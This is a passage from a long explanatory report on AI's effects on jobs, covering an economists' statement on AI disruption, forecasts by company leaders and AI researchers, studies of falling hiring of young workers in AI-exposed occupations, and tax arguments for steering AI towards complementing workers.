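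A drag can be very small, though. The same panel's average unemployment forecast rose only from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027. "Net change" also leaves out displacement, so an economist who answered "no change" to the Journal could still have signed a warning about displacement.

Acemoglu took part in the Journal's survey and signed the statement five weeks later. The day after the statement was released, he told Guggenheim that AI's acceleration around the start of 2026 had surprised him, especially in programming and simple office tasks. He said AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years and that the disruption "would be huge".

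A month earlier he had expected about 5% of tasks to be profitably automated over the same period. The two figures are closer than they look, because firms don't automate everything that AI can do. A tenth of the American labour force is about 17 million people. If AI could do all their work but employers found it worthwhile to replace only half of them, roughly eight or nine million people would lose their jobs over a decade.

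### Company leaders and AI forecasters

The heads of AI companies have predicted much larger effects. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear and that wealth would increase enormously. By contrast, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast unemployment of about 6% even with rapid AI progress.

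Acemoglu told Guggenheim that Amodei has also predicted that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) will do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years. Acemoglu called this "still unrealistic". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in an essay on 14 July 2026 that AI's impact would perhaps be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution. The essay also proposed a board of technical experts to regulate AI. His estimate is hard to check, unlike Amodei's unemployment figure, which will be clearly right or wrong by about 2030.

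These leaders see new models before anyone else does, so their views on what AI will be able to do deserve attention. That early access is less useful for predicting unemployment, which also depends on how other companies hire and what customers buy. The leaders also have a financial interest in what the public believes, and their message has changed. Days before the statement came out, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were softening their forecasts of job losses and presenting AI as an aid to productivity, according to The Next Web. Employees of AI companies gave a median growth forecast of 2.5%, which suggests they are considerably more cautious than their leaders sound in public.

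The forecasts of the fastest change come from people who study AI progress. The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a large change.

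The November forecast is for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

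Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts because of an estimate by METR, where Cunningham works. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. That would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. But METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at 1.3, AI would be adding very little. The forecasts moved a long way on one uncertain estimate about one company, so they could move back. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

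Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on 27 November, Erdil gave a 20% chance that before 2029 there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development until it is more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

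Erdil is much less cautious than the economists. His median date for full automation is 2040, while they expect more than half of adults still to be in the labour force in 2050, even if AI progress is rapid. In 2024, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour. Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about the date of full automation, and with the typical economist about what would happen to the economy afterwards.

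All the economists' surveys described here came before the November revision. The Karger survey also closed before economists had time to absorb much of the progress that surprised Acemoglu. They might now put the probability of rapid progress well above 14%. But if their views of its effects haven't changed, even certainty about rapid progress would raise their median growth forecast only to 3.5%.

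### How economists with modest forecasts could sign

Economists who think a transformation unlikely can still accept the statement, partly because its wording is hedged. Its comparison with the Industrial Revolution may also be a weaker claim than it seems. Brad DeLong, an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, did not sign, and comments on the text in a repost of Smith's *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026). He calls the comparison misleading because the change between 1775 and 1875 was not especially large compared with what came later, and stands out because it was the first of its kind. He considers it possible, though not established, that AI will compress a wave of change that has usually taken thirty years into ten.

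An unlikely event can still be worth a warning if it is bad enough. The study gives an 80% interval for labour force participation, which normally leaves a tenth of the probability below its lower end. An economist who accepts that interval and the study's 14% chance of rapid progress would see about one chance in seventy that rapid progress will push participation below 45.5% by 2050, leaving some 47 million fewer people in the labour force than at the 2025 rate. That risk is a strong argument for cheap precautions, such as better data and faster benefit payments, but a weaker one for measures that would cost a lot if the danger never came.

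The survey respondents and the signatories are also largely different people. Karger and colleagues chose whom to invite and adjusted the results for those who did not reply. The statement's organisers wanted agreement, and McAfee and Noah Smith both report that at least some invitations went out through friends. Even if all of the hundred or so economists who originally signed had high forecasts, they could not move the median of a profession with many thousands of members. Acemoglu and Furman, however, both contributed to the Journal's survey and signed the statement.

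Brynjolfsson thinks economists have changed their minds, and told the New York Times that there has been "a notable change in the profession", as Platformer reports. The best evidence for this is Acemoglu, but he has changed his mind only about jobs, which he now worries about more. His growth forecast is about as low as it was in 2024. He told the Times that if AI did to office work what robots did to factories, only faster, it "would be really disruptive, really costly for people's livelihoods".

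The cautious wording and the small chance of disaster explain most of the puzzle. Some people have probably changed their minds too, but it is impossible to tell how many from the statement, because nobody asked the same people to sign it a year earlier.

### What a signature shows

Whether someone signed the statement is a poor indicator of their forecast. Acemoglu expects little growth from AI but signed because he welcomed the closing passage about steering. McAfee refused because he rejected that passage, although he expects AI to become radically more powerful.

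Signatories who want the same policy can read the text differently, and the list of names does not show this. Kurz, who signed although he found the text too weak, told Guggenheim that it gives governments no principle to follow. He wants it to say that companies can choose how to design AI and should design it to help workers instead of replacing them. Acemoglu, who also signed, wants much the same thing, but he thought the text said what mattered and was happy with its closing sentence.

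The organisers got broad agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague", in the words of Axios. That put Smith off. He argues in Noahpinion that if the organisers later publish a second statement with actual policies, few people will remember who signed only the first, so signing now amounts to supporting proposals he has not seen. He says he would consider signing if they added specifics.

DeLong also suspects the statement of being a "marketing funnel for one faction's agenda", though he can't tell which faction. He thinks people who open a conversation by demanding agreement that "we must do something" usually have a specific proposal in mind that they could not have won agreement for at the start. But he is not sure he would have refused to sign if asked, because the statement seems to him "such a slender thing".

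This worry is reasonable when it concerns the signatories' reputations. Anyone who wants to claim that economists support a particular AI tax could cite a list with 16 Nobel laureates on it, and most of the people on the list could not easily object. But this does not show that a hidden programme exists. Acemoglu has set out his agenda openly in books and repeated it on the day he signed.

Dave Karpf, a political scientist, argues that AI companies depend on a general feeling that their products are the future, and that they sustain it with a steady supply of manifestos, demonstrations and open letters. He thinks the content of this letter hardly matters compared with its alarming title and the Nobel laureates named below it, several of whom are known as sceptics. He also calls it "a request for research funding", and compares it to a letter from political scientists asking governments to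 pay for more political science.

The charge has some basis, since Korinek and some of the signatories work for AI companies, and Brynjolfsson's own laboratory produces the kind of better data he wants. But other facts don't fit it well. Acemoglu used the occasion to call the AI companies' main goal "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", which would be unlikely in an advertising campaign for them. The companies' chief executives had also just begun to play down fears of job losses, which would be strange if the companies wanted those fears in the news that week.

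John Cochrane, McAfee, Smith and Henderson disagree with the statement, though Karpf also asks what academic economist would. He misses their disagreement because his summary of the third point includes the request for research but leaves out steering. Without the word "steering", the statement would be close to the empty document he describes, and it would probably have had more signatures.

Judging by their comments to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the organisers would answer the complaint about vagueness by saying that people can agree on the urgency before they agree on the measures. Korinek says that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Cunningham compares the present to driving in fog and calls for a coordinated effort "to bring clarity to a confusing situation". DeLong instead wants thought first, then a rough consensus, then action. He finds it self-contradictory to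 say that people "must act now to understand".

The organisers' answer works for some actions but not others. A government can start collecting better data on job losses before anyone agrees on what to do about them, since Acemoglu and McAfee would both use the results. This kind of research could also help answer two of the open questions DeLong lists: how much more people will buy as AI makes things cheaper, and how much human work each unit will still need. A government can also repair its unemployment office without knowing which jobs will go. But it cannot steer AI with a tax or a rule that favours one kind until people agree on which kind they want.

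## What employment and productivity data show so far

Economists have not found widespread job losses from AI in the United States. The strongest evidence of harm is that people in their early twenties are getting fewer jobs in occupations such as software development and customer service. Economists still disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The study was first published in August 2025, and its newest version covers January 2021 to June 2026. It includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that used ADP throughout that period. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, based on GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks, and follows employment from November 2022, when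 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grown by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest, so the shortfall is 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. About half of it comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so it would be wrong to say that young people have lost 19% of exposed jobs.

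Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of economy-wide displacement.

The employment gap among young workers comes from hiring. Since 2022 they have become less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in jobs with little exposure. Most of the people affected were never hired, which matters for benefit systems designed for people who lose a job. Base pay has hardly diverged, although the payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares.

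The study also has a result relevant to steering AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a task (automation) or work through it with the model. Employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points more slowly for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation. Working with the model was not linked to slower job growth for young workers, and was linked to slightly faster job growth for people over 40.

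That fits the distinction between substitutes and complements, but both uses involve the same model, so the difference may depend more on employers' choices than on what AI companies build. The conversation records also date from 2025 and 2026, long after the decline began, so firms may have cut junior hiring for other reasons and turned to automation afterwards.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research now update the figures every month in the *Canaries Dashboard*, which covers 4.6 million workers at 25,000 firms in more than 730 occupations. In July, Lichtenberg reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was falling by more than 4% a year. By the October update, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen over the past year by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men, faster than the averages of 4.5% and 2.5% a year since ChatGPT's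 release. Among home health aides, whose work is little exposed to AI, employment has grown fastest for the youngest workers.

### Other explanations for weak youth hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology firms were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may have made it harder to train beginners, and school closures may have left graduates less prepared. Torsten Slok of Apollo blames a job market in which firms neither hire nor fire much (Fortune, 2026). Such a market hurts young people most because they depend on new hiring. Brynjolfsson told Fortune that the problem, whatever it is, is not going away.

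Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations. To test other explanations, they compare occupations that are alike in some respect other than AI exposure. The table gives the gap in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that have used ADP since 2018.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in percentage points |
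|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates does not change the result, but the test may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. It measures sensitivity using rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods.

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, holding education constant removes part of AI's own effect. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, the adjusted figure is closer to the truth. John Cochrane prefers the second explanation. On the Cato Institute podcast, he called the evidence on young workers "anecdotal" and suggested that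 many graduates are badly prepared for a world of technology. But that evidence includes payroll records for millions of people, and employment has also declined in exposed jobs that few graduates hold.

The timing also fits poorly with a simple explanation based on AI. Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, gaining 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and have since lost 30. By November 2022 they were roughly back to their earlier position. The decline then continued for more than three years and took another 17 points, so it did more than reverse the boom.

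In their February note *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argued that interest rates were a poor explanation for the extra fall in entry-level hiring. But with their fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier falls mostly to other causes. This later timing is more believable than an immediate effect, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks of its release. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK from 2022 onwards, but AI's role in the start of those declines is open to the same doubt.

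Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and weak youth hiring. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements and found that it explains much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who are young. The two teams identify junior workers differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

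The payroll results may also not represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs grew 13 points less than in the least exposed at ADP's clients, but only 2 points less in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of households. That 2-point gap is within the survey's margin of error. The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between them comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster.

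The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration in 2024, which may have distorted the comparison. ADP's sample contains few very small firms and, by design, no new ones, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to those firms. There is good evidence that young people are losing ground in exposed office jobs, but because of these limitations, the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole economy.

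### Studies that find little effect

Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked at the whole workforce. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, a shrinking share of workers would be in the occupations at greatest risk. Writing for Brookings, they describe a broadly stable mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They also checked whether people from exposed occupations made up a growing share of the unemployed and found no such pattern, as reported in NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*

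This is good evidence against mass displacement up to the summer of 2025, but the method would not detect a smaller change. Young workers in the exposed occupations made up only about 4% of employment in ADP's sample. If a tenth of their jobs disappeared, the share of all workers in exposed occupations would barely change.

A study by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, also found little effect, with consistent results across five measures of exposure to AI (EIG 2025).

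Unlike the American studies, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has data on which workers use AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how the earnings of chatbot users and similar non-users changed after ChatGPT came out, and made the same comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not.

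The estimates show no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours, and are precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. But about 17% of users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking its output. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'.

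The Danish study is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for weak youth hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI, but workplaces that encouraged AI use had not cut young staff more than other workplaces. If employers were replacing beginners with chatbots, the workplaces that encouraged AI use should have cut more.

The comparison is limited because even at workplaces with no AI initiative, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot for their job, so the two groups were not very different. Employers that had not adopted AI might also have held back on hiring because they expected to need fewer people later. The study is strong evidence about early chatbots, but its records end in December 2024, before AI systems could carry out long pieces of work by themselves, so it is weaker evidence about the tools firms use now.

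*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, Apollo, 2026) compares 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. In the 11 high-exposure occupations, where people use Claude for the most tasks, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2022 than in the others. The effect on employment was not statistically significant, but this should not count as evidence that jobs are safe, because the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. The wage result is also fragile, because it shrinks to less than 2 points if the cut-off for high exposure is slightly lower or higher.

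### Firms that adopt AI often hire more

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, to link AI spending to employment records for 21,559 American firms. The heaviest adopters increased their workforce by about 10% after taking up AI, and their entry-level staff by 12%. Light adopters showed no significant change. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that the growth took place over two years and that the heavy adopters spent an average of only $33.67 per employee a month on AI.

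Firms that adopt AI heavily differ from others in ways that make them likely to grow anyway. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* notes that they are more technical, pay better and more often have venture capital. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire people in the same month without one causing the other.

Even if AI did cause the hiring, total employment could still fall. Suppose a design agency uses AI to cut its prices and takes clients from a rival. The agency hires five people and the rival lets eight go. A study of adopters would count five new jobs, even though the occupation as a whole lost three. Kharazian and colleagues, who compare firms, and Brynjolfsson's team, which compares occupations, could therefore both be right.

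Older forms of AI had mixed effects of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) followed AI and machine learning from 2010 to 2023. Firms wanted less labour for the tasks that AI could do, but two effects offset this. Workers with only a few affected tasks could spend more time on the rest, and firms that adopted AI grew. Murray reports in *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market* that roles exposed to AI did not lose jobs relative to others between 2014 and 2023. Nearly all of that period came before generative AI, so the result does not show that such offsets will continue.

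### Why measures of exposure disagree

Nearly all of these studies depend on a measure of AI exposure. Edlich and Slok compare five such measures. Two use records of conversations with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. A third matches AI's abilities to those each job needs, a fourth has GPT-4 rate each task, and the fifth compares job descriptions and advertisements with a list of AI skills.

Measures of AI exposure disagree about software developers, for example. Stanford's dashboard, which uses GPT-4's ratings, puts them in the most exposed fifth of occupations. On the measure based on Claude, they score 0.29 out of 1, slightly below middle school teachers and far below the 0.5 that Edlich and Slok require for high exposure. Computer programmers, whom American statistics count separately, score 0.75, the highest of any occupation. This is probably because programmers mostly write code, while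 the official list of tasks for developers also includes planning systems and finding out what customers need.

The choice of which occupations to count as exposed to AI can change a study's result. According to official figures, the number of software developers grew by 7.8% between 2022 and 2024, while the number of programmers fell by 17.2%. A researcher who counts both occupations as exposed will find mixed results, while one who counts only programmers will find a steep fall and will also put developers in the comparison group.

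Measures of AI exposure agree about hairdressers and dancers, whose work AI can hardly do, but, as Slok explains for Apollo (2026), they disagree about jobs that combine many different tasks. Estimates of what AI could do also tend to be higher because they ignore whether anyone finds it worth paying for. When four AI models rated the same job data, the share of highly exposed occupations ranged from 14% to 51%, according to LISER's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*. In some cases, switching models reversed the predicted effect on employment.

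The choice of measure does not fully explain the disagreement about jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternative measures, and with each one, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%. EIG's results also held across five measures. The studies differ at least as much because some look at young people and others at people of all ages.

### Unemployment, growth, productivity and the labour share

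Employment figures for the whole economy show little change. On the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane put unemployment at 4.1%, about where it had been for a couple of years. Smith points out in Noahpinion that employment rates for people aged 20 to 24, people aged 25 to 54 and young graduates are all about the same as before ChatGPT. These rates could hold steady even if fewer young people worked in jobs exposed to AI, because someone who fails to become a programmer may work in a shop instead, and the employment rate counts both jobs equally.

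The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. That is well above the 2.5% that economists typically forecast for 2030, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. Part of the growth came from consumer spending and part from business investment in data centres and other AI infrastructure, which adds to GDP even if nobody ever does useful work with it.

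Growth in output per hour would be a better sign that AI was making work more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so it shows no sign of a recent acceleration. AI may still have had an effect, since productivity also changes with the business cycle and the mix of industries.

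Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. This measure of the labour share is on course to stay below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). Automation could explain this, but so could higher profits from strong demand for chips or from large companies facing less competition. The measure also leaves out what self-employed people earn, so it can fall when more people work for themselves.

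None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, because there is no American economy without AI to compare them with. The studies of occupations and firms are more informative, despite their faults, because they are designed to provide such a comparison.

### How long a shock could stay hidden

A rough calculation shows why the unemployment rate has not moved. If employment of young people in AI-exposed jobs had grown as fast as other employment, total employment in ADP's sample would be about 0.9% higher, which averages out to a quarter of a percentage point a year over three and a half years. Even if every missing worker were unemployed, the rate would rise too slowly to trigger the Sahm rule, a recession indicator based on a rise of half a point within about a year. In practice, many have found other work or are not looking for a job.

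Productivity data are even harder to interpret. If yearly productivity growth normally strays from its trend by about one percentage point, average growth over n years strays by about 1/√n points, and extra growth would have to be about twice that to stand out from normal variation. The 0.68 points a year that Aghion and Bunel expect from AI would take about nine years to detect. Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1 points would take more than 400 years, while an increase of five points would be clear within a year.

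Those figures assume that the gains start at once, but firms often spend money on reorganising before they see any benefit, so productivity may stay flat or dip before rising. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. Ma (2026) reports in *AI is everywhere except in the data* that Slok raised this possibility in February but was not sure that it applied to AI.

The delays below are rough estimates and depend on the size of the shock.

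| Series | How long a real shock could go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Payroll records by age and occupation | One to two years, if firms hire fewer beginners |
| Census household surveys | More than two years for a small group, plus the wait for publication |
| Unemployment rate | A few months for mass layoffs; indefinitely for a slow fall in hiring |
| Output per hour | About nine years for a moderate gain; under a year for a very large one |
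| Labour share | A few quarters for a large fall, but years to establish the cause |
| GDP | Indefinitely, because it can grow while workers lose their jobs |

The estimate for payroll records is based on how long the decline in youth hiring took to become statistically significant with full controls. Household surveys are slower because they reach few people in any one age group and occupation. The monthly survey behind the unemployment rate covers about 60,000 households, which is enough to estimate a national rate but not a rate for a group as small as 23-year-old accountants.

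Cochrane's advice to wait and react in real time is reasonable for mass layoffs, because unemployment claims would rise within weeks. It works less well for a gradual decline in hiring, which causes no surge in claims. Although ADP had the records all along, the first version of the payroll study appeared nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and economists still disagree about the cause.

This supports Korinek's warning that waiting for certainty means acting too late. The wage collapse in his and Suh's fastest scenario would be much easier to see than the present decline in hiring, but a government that wanted proof of the cause before acting could still lose most of the three years it had. But the harm so far has been small enough that a late response would not have been a disaster. Uncertainty about the cause is also a bigger problem for steering AI than for helping people, since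 a young person without a job needs help whether the reason is AI or interest rates.

Better records could shorten the delay. ADP removes firms' identities from the data it gives researchers, so Brynjolfsson's team cannot check which employers use AI. For Humlum and Vestergaard, Statistics Denmark matched survey answers about AI use to official pay records. If an American agency did the same every few months, economists could see whether firms that give AI agents long tasks are hiring fewer beginners than similar firms that don't.

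## The case for steering AI through institutions

Economists who want to steer AI argue that companies choose what kinds of AI to build and buy, that private incentives lead them to replace workers more often than is good for society, and that governments can change those incentives. This argument does not require proof that AI has already destroyed jobs. Critics mostly dispute the claim about private incentives. Economists usually want to see a market failure, a reason why people acting on market prices make wasteful choices, before they support intervention.

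Smith writes in Noahpinion that the statement's call for steering is the main idea of *Power and Progress* (2023), a book by Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson. They argue that new technology does not automatically make most people better off, and that much depends on who chooses its direction. Brynjolfsson made a related argument in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. He wrote that machines that imitate people make workers easier to replace and weaken their bargaining power, while machines that extend what people can do leave workers able to claim a share of the gains. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, he again called for AI that will "complement humans rather than simply imitate them".

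### Which technologies help workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn about $79,000 a year in the United States:

- An automator tells anyone with a screwdriver what to do. Airlines no longer need trained mechanics, so pay falls even if they hire more people.
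- An assistant suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork. Mechanics can deal with harder faults, but beginners can now compete with experienced colleagues.
- A training tool teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so nobody's skills lose value.

They then sort technologies into five types, mostly with examples from an electrician's work.

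| What the technology does | Example | Effect on the value of workers' skills |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | Up or down, because more output can lower its price |
| Improves machines that workers already use | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down, for the same reason |
| Takes over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cables | Down |
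| Lets less expert people do expert tasks | Blood oxygen meter | Up for newcomers, often down for experts |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Up |

By their definition, only technologies that create new tasks are certain to be good for workers. They also think new tasks are the main reason two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share of income towards zero. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980, automation mainly displaced factory and office workers, while most of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, so a technology that creates plenty of work does not necessarily help the people it displaces.

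### Why companies might automate too much

Cochrane asked on the Cato Institute podcast, "Where's the market failure?" The economist Joshua Gans asks Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson the same question. Economists knew that fossil fuels were a problem because the price of fuel left out the cost of pollution, and Gans wants to know what the price of AI leaves out.

The harm to displaced workers is one possible reason to steer AI. An employer who replaces a worker keeps the savings and pays for none of the worker's losses. This is not always a market failure, because the economy as a whole is richer if customers and owners gain more than the worker loses. But the wage can make replacement look cheaper than it really is.

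Suppose an insurance clerk costs an employer $50,000 a year, and software could do the same work for $48,000. The clerk's best alternative is a job in a shop, where her work would be worth $35,000. If the employer buys the software, it saves $2,000 and she loses $15,000. The economy has spent $48,000 on software to free up $35,000 worth of work, so it is $13,000 poorer.

If the clerk's pay could fall to $47,000, she would keep her job and there would be no waste. The waste occurs only if something, such as a union contract or a company-wide pay scale, keeps her pay from falling. Economists call the gap between a worker's pay and her next best option a rent. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents, which would make such waste more common than it would be by chance. Managers may choose a technology that lowers total output if it raises the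 owners' share enough.

Job losses also harm people other than the workers who lose them. When many people in one place lose their jobs, early deaths, family breakdown and drug abuse increase, and the employers who made the cuts do not pay for the damage. Workers cannot easily protect themselves, because private insurers do not cover the risk of an occupation becoming obsolete. These are ordinary market failures, but not all of them justify steering AI. Public insurance would address the lack of private insurance more directly than a rule about software.

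Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also think AI developers have the wrong incentives. The largest companies already know how to sell automation software, and start-ups build what those companies might buy. Many researchers regard machines that surpass people at everything as the highest goal of their field. The three economists say there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI work goes into automation, so the evidence for this part of their argument is thin. They also accept that AI designed to help workers may be less profitable, and that the market should eventually catch up if the only problem is a lack of mature products.

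### A tax system that favours machines

Taxes give a more concrete answer to Cochrane. Suppose a firm can have a job done by a worker who costs 16 before tax or by a machine that costs 18.

| | Cost before tax | Cost to the firm, with 25% tax on workers and 5% on machines | Cost to the firm, with 15% tax on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 16 | 20 | 18.4 |
| Machine | 18 | 18.9 | 20.7 |

The firm saves 1.1 by automating when taxes are unequal, even though the machine uses 2 more in resources than the worker, but it keeps the worker when taxes are equal. Both choices make sense for the firm given the prices it faces.

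The 25% and 5% are average American tax rates on labour and capital in recent decades, as Sara Brown reports for the MIT Sloan School of Management. The rates come from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, in which Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) put taxes on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. They found that taxes on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

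Taxes on machines have since fallen further. In 2025, Congress permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of equipment and software in the year they buy them. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that this cut the rate on corporate equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and on ready-made software from 20.2% to 1.8%. Research and development has a rate of minus 47.2%, so the government subsidises it whether the resulting AI will help workers or replace them.

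The example is simplified, because these rates apply to the return on an investment rather than to its price. A 1.8% tax on the return adds less than 2% to the yearly cost of software. If the firm's machine were software taxed at that rate, it would cost about 18.3 after tax. The firm would choose the software even if it used up to 23% more resources than the worker.

Critics dispute that machines have a tax advantage. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* puts the top federal tax rate at about 40% for both labour and capital, and attributes low estimates of the rate on capital mostly to accounting timing. But that timing has real financial value, because a firm that can deduct a machine's whole cost at once faces no company-level tax on an investment that only just breaks even. The 40% rate applies to highly profitable investments, which firms would make anyway, so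 it is a poor guide to whether they will replace one more worker.

The critics are right that immediate deduction does not favour machines over workers, because firms deduct wages immediately too. Most of the tax gap between the two comes from income and payroll taxes on wages, so a government could narrow it by cutting those taxes instead of taxing machines more. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, warns that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth, and this approach would also avoid that risk. But the government would have to replace the lost revenue from other sources.

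Acemoglu and his colleagues would also like equal tax treatment for training, but firms already get much of it. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the corporate marginal effective tax rate on firm-specific training at 1.8%, the same as for software. The tax disadvantage therefore comes from employing people rather than training them.

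Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that the best tax rates for the 2010s would have been about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Switching to them would have cut the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raised employment by 4%. Welfare would have risen by the equivalent of only 0.38% of consumption, partly because people who work more give up time they value. The result depends on how much less people would save if capital taxes rose. Many economic models imply that capital taxes should eventually be zero, but Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo assume a more modest fall in saving and a government that must balance its budget.

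Tax changes may also affect firms' choices only slowly. The Congressional Research Service expects the 2025 deductions to raise business investment by about 1.4%, so repealing them would probably slow automation only a little. Equal taxes are a good idea if the estimates are right, but they would not be enough to redirect a technology improving as quickly as AI.

### Other ways to change what companies build

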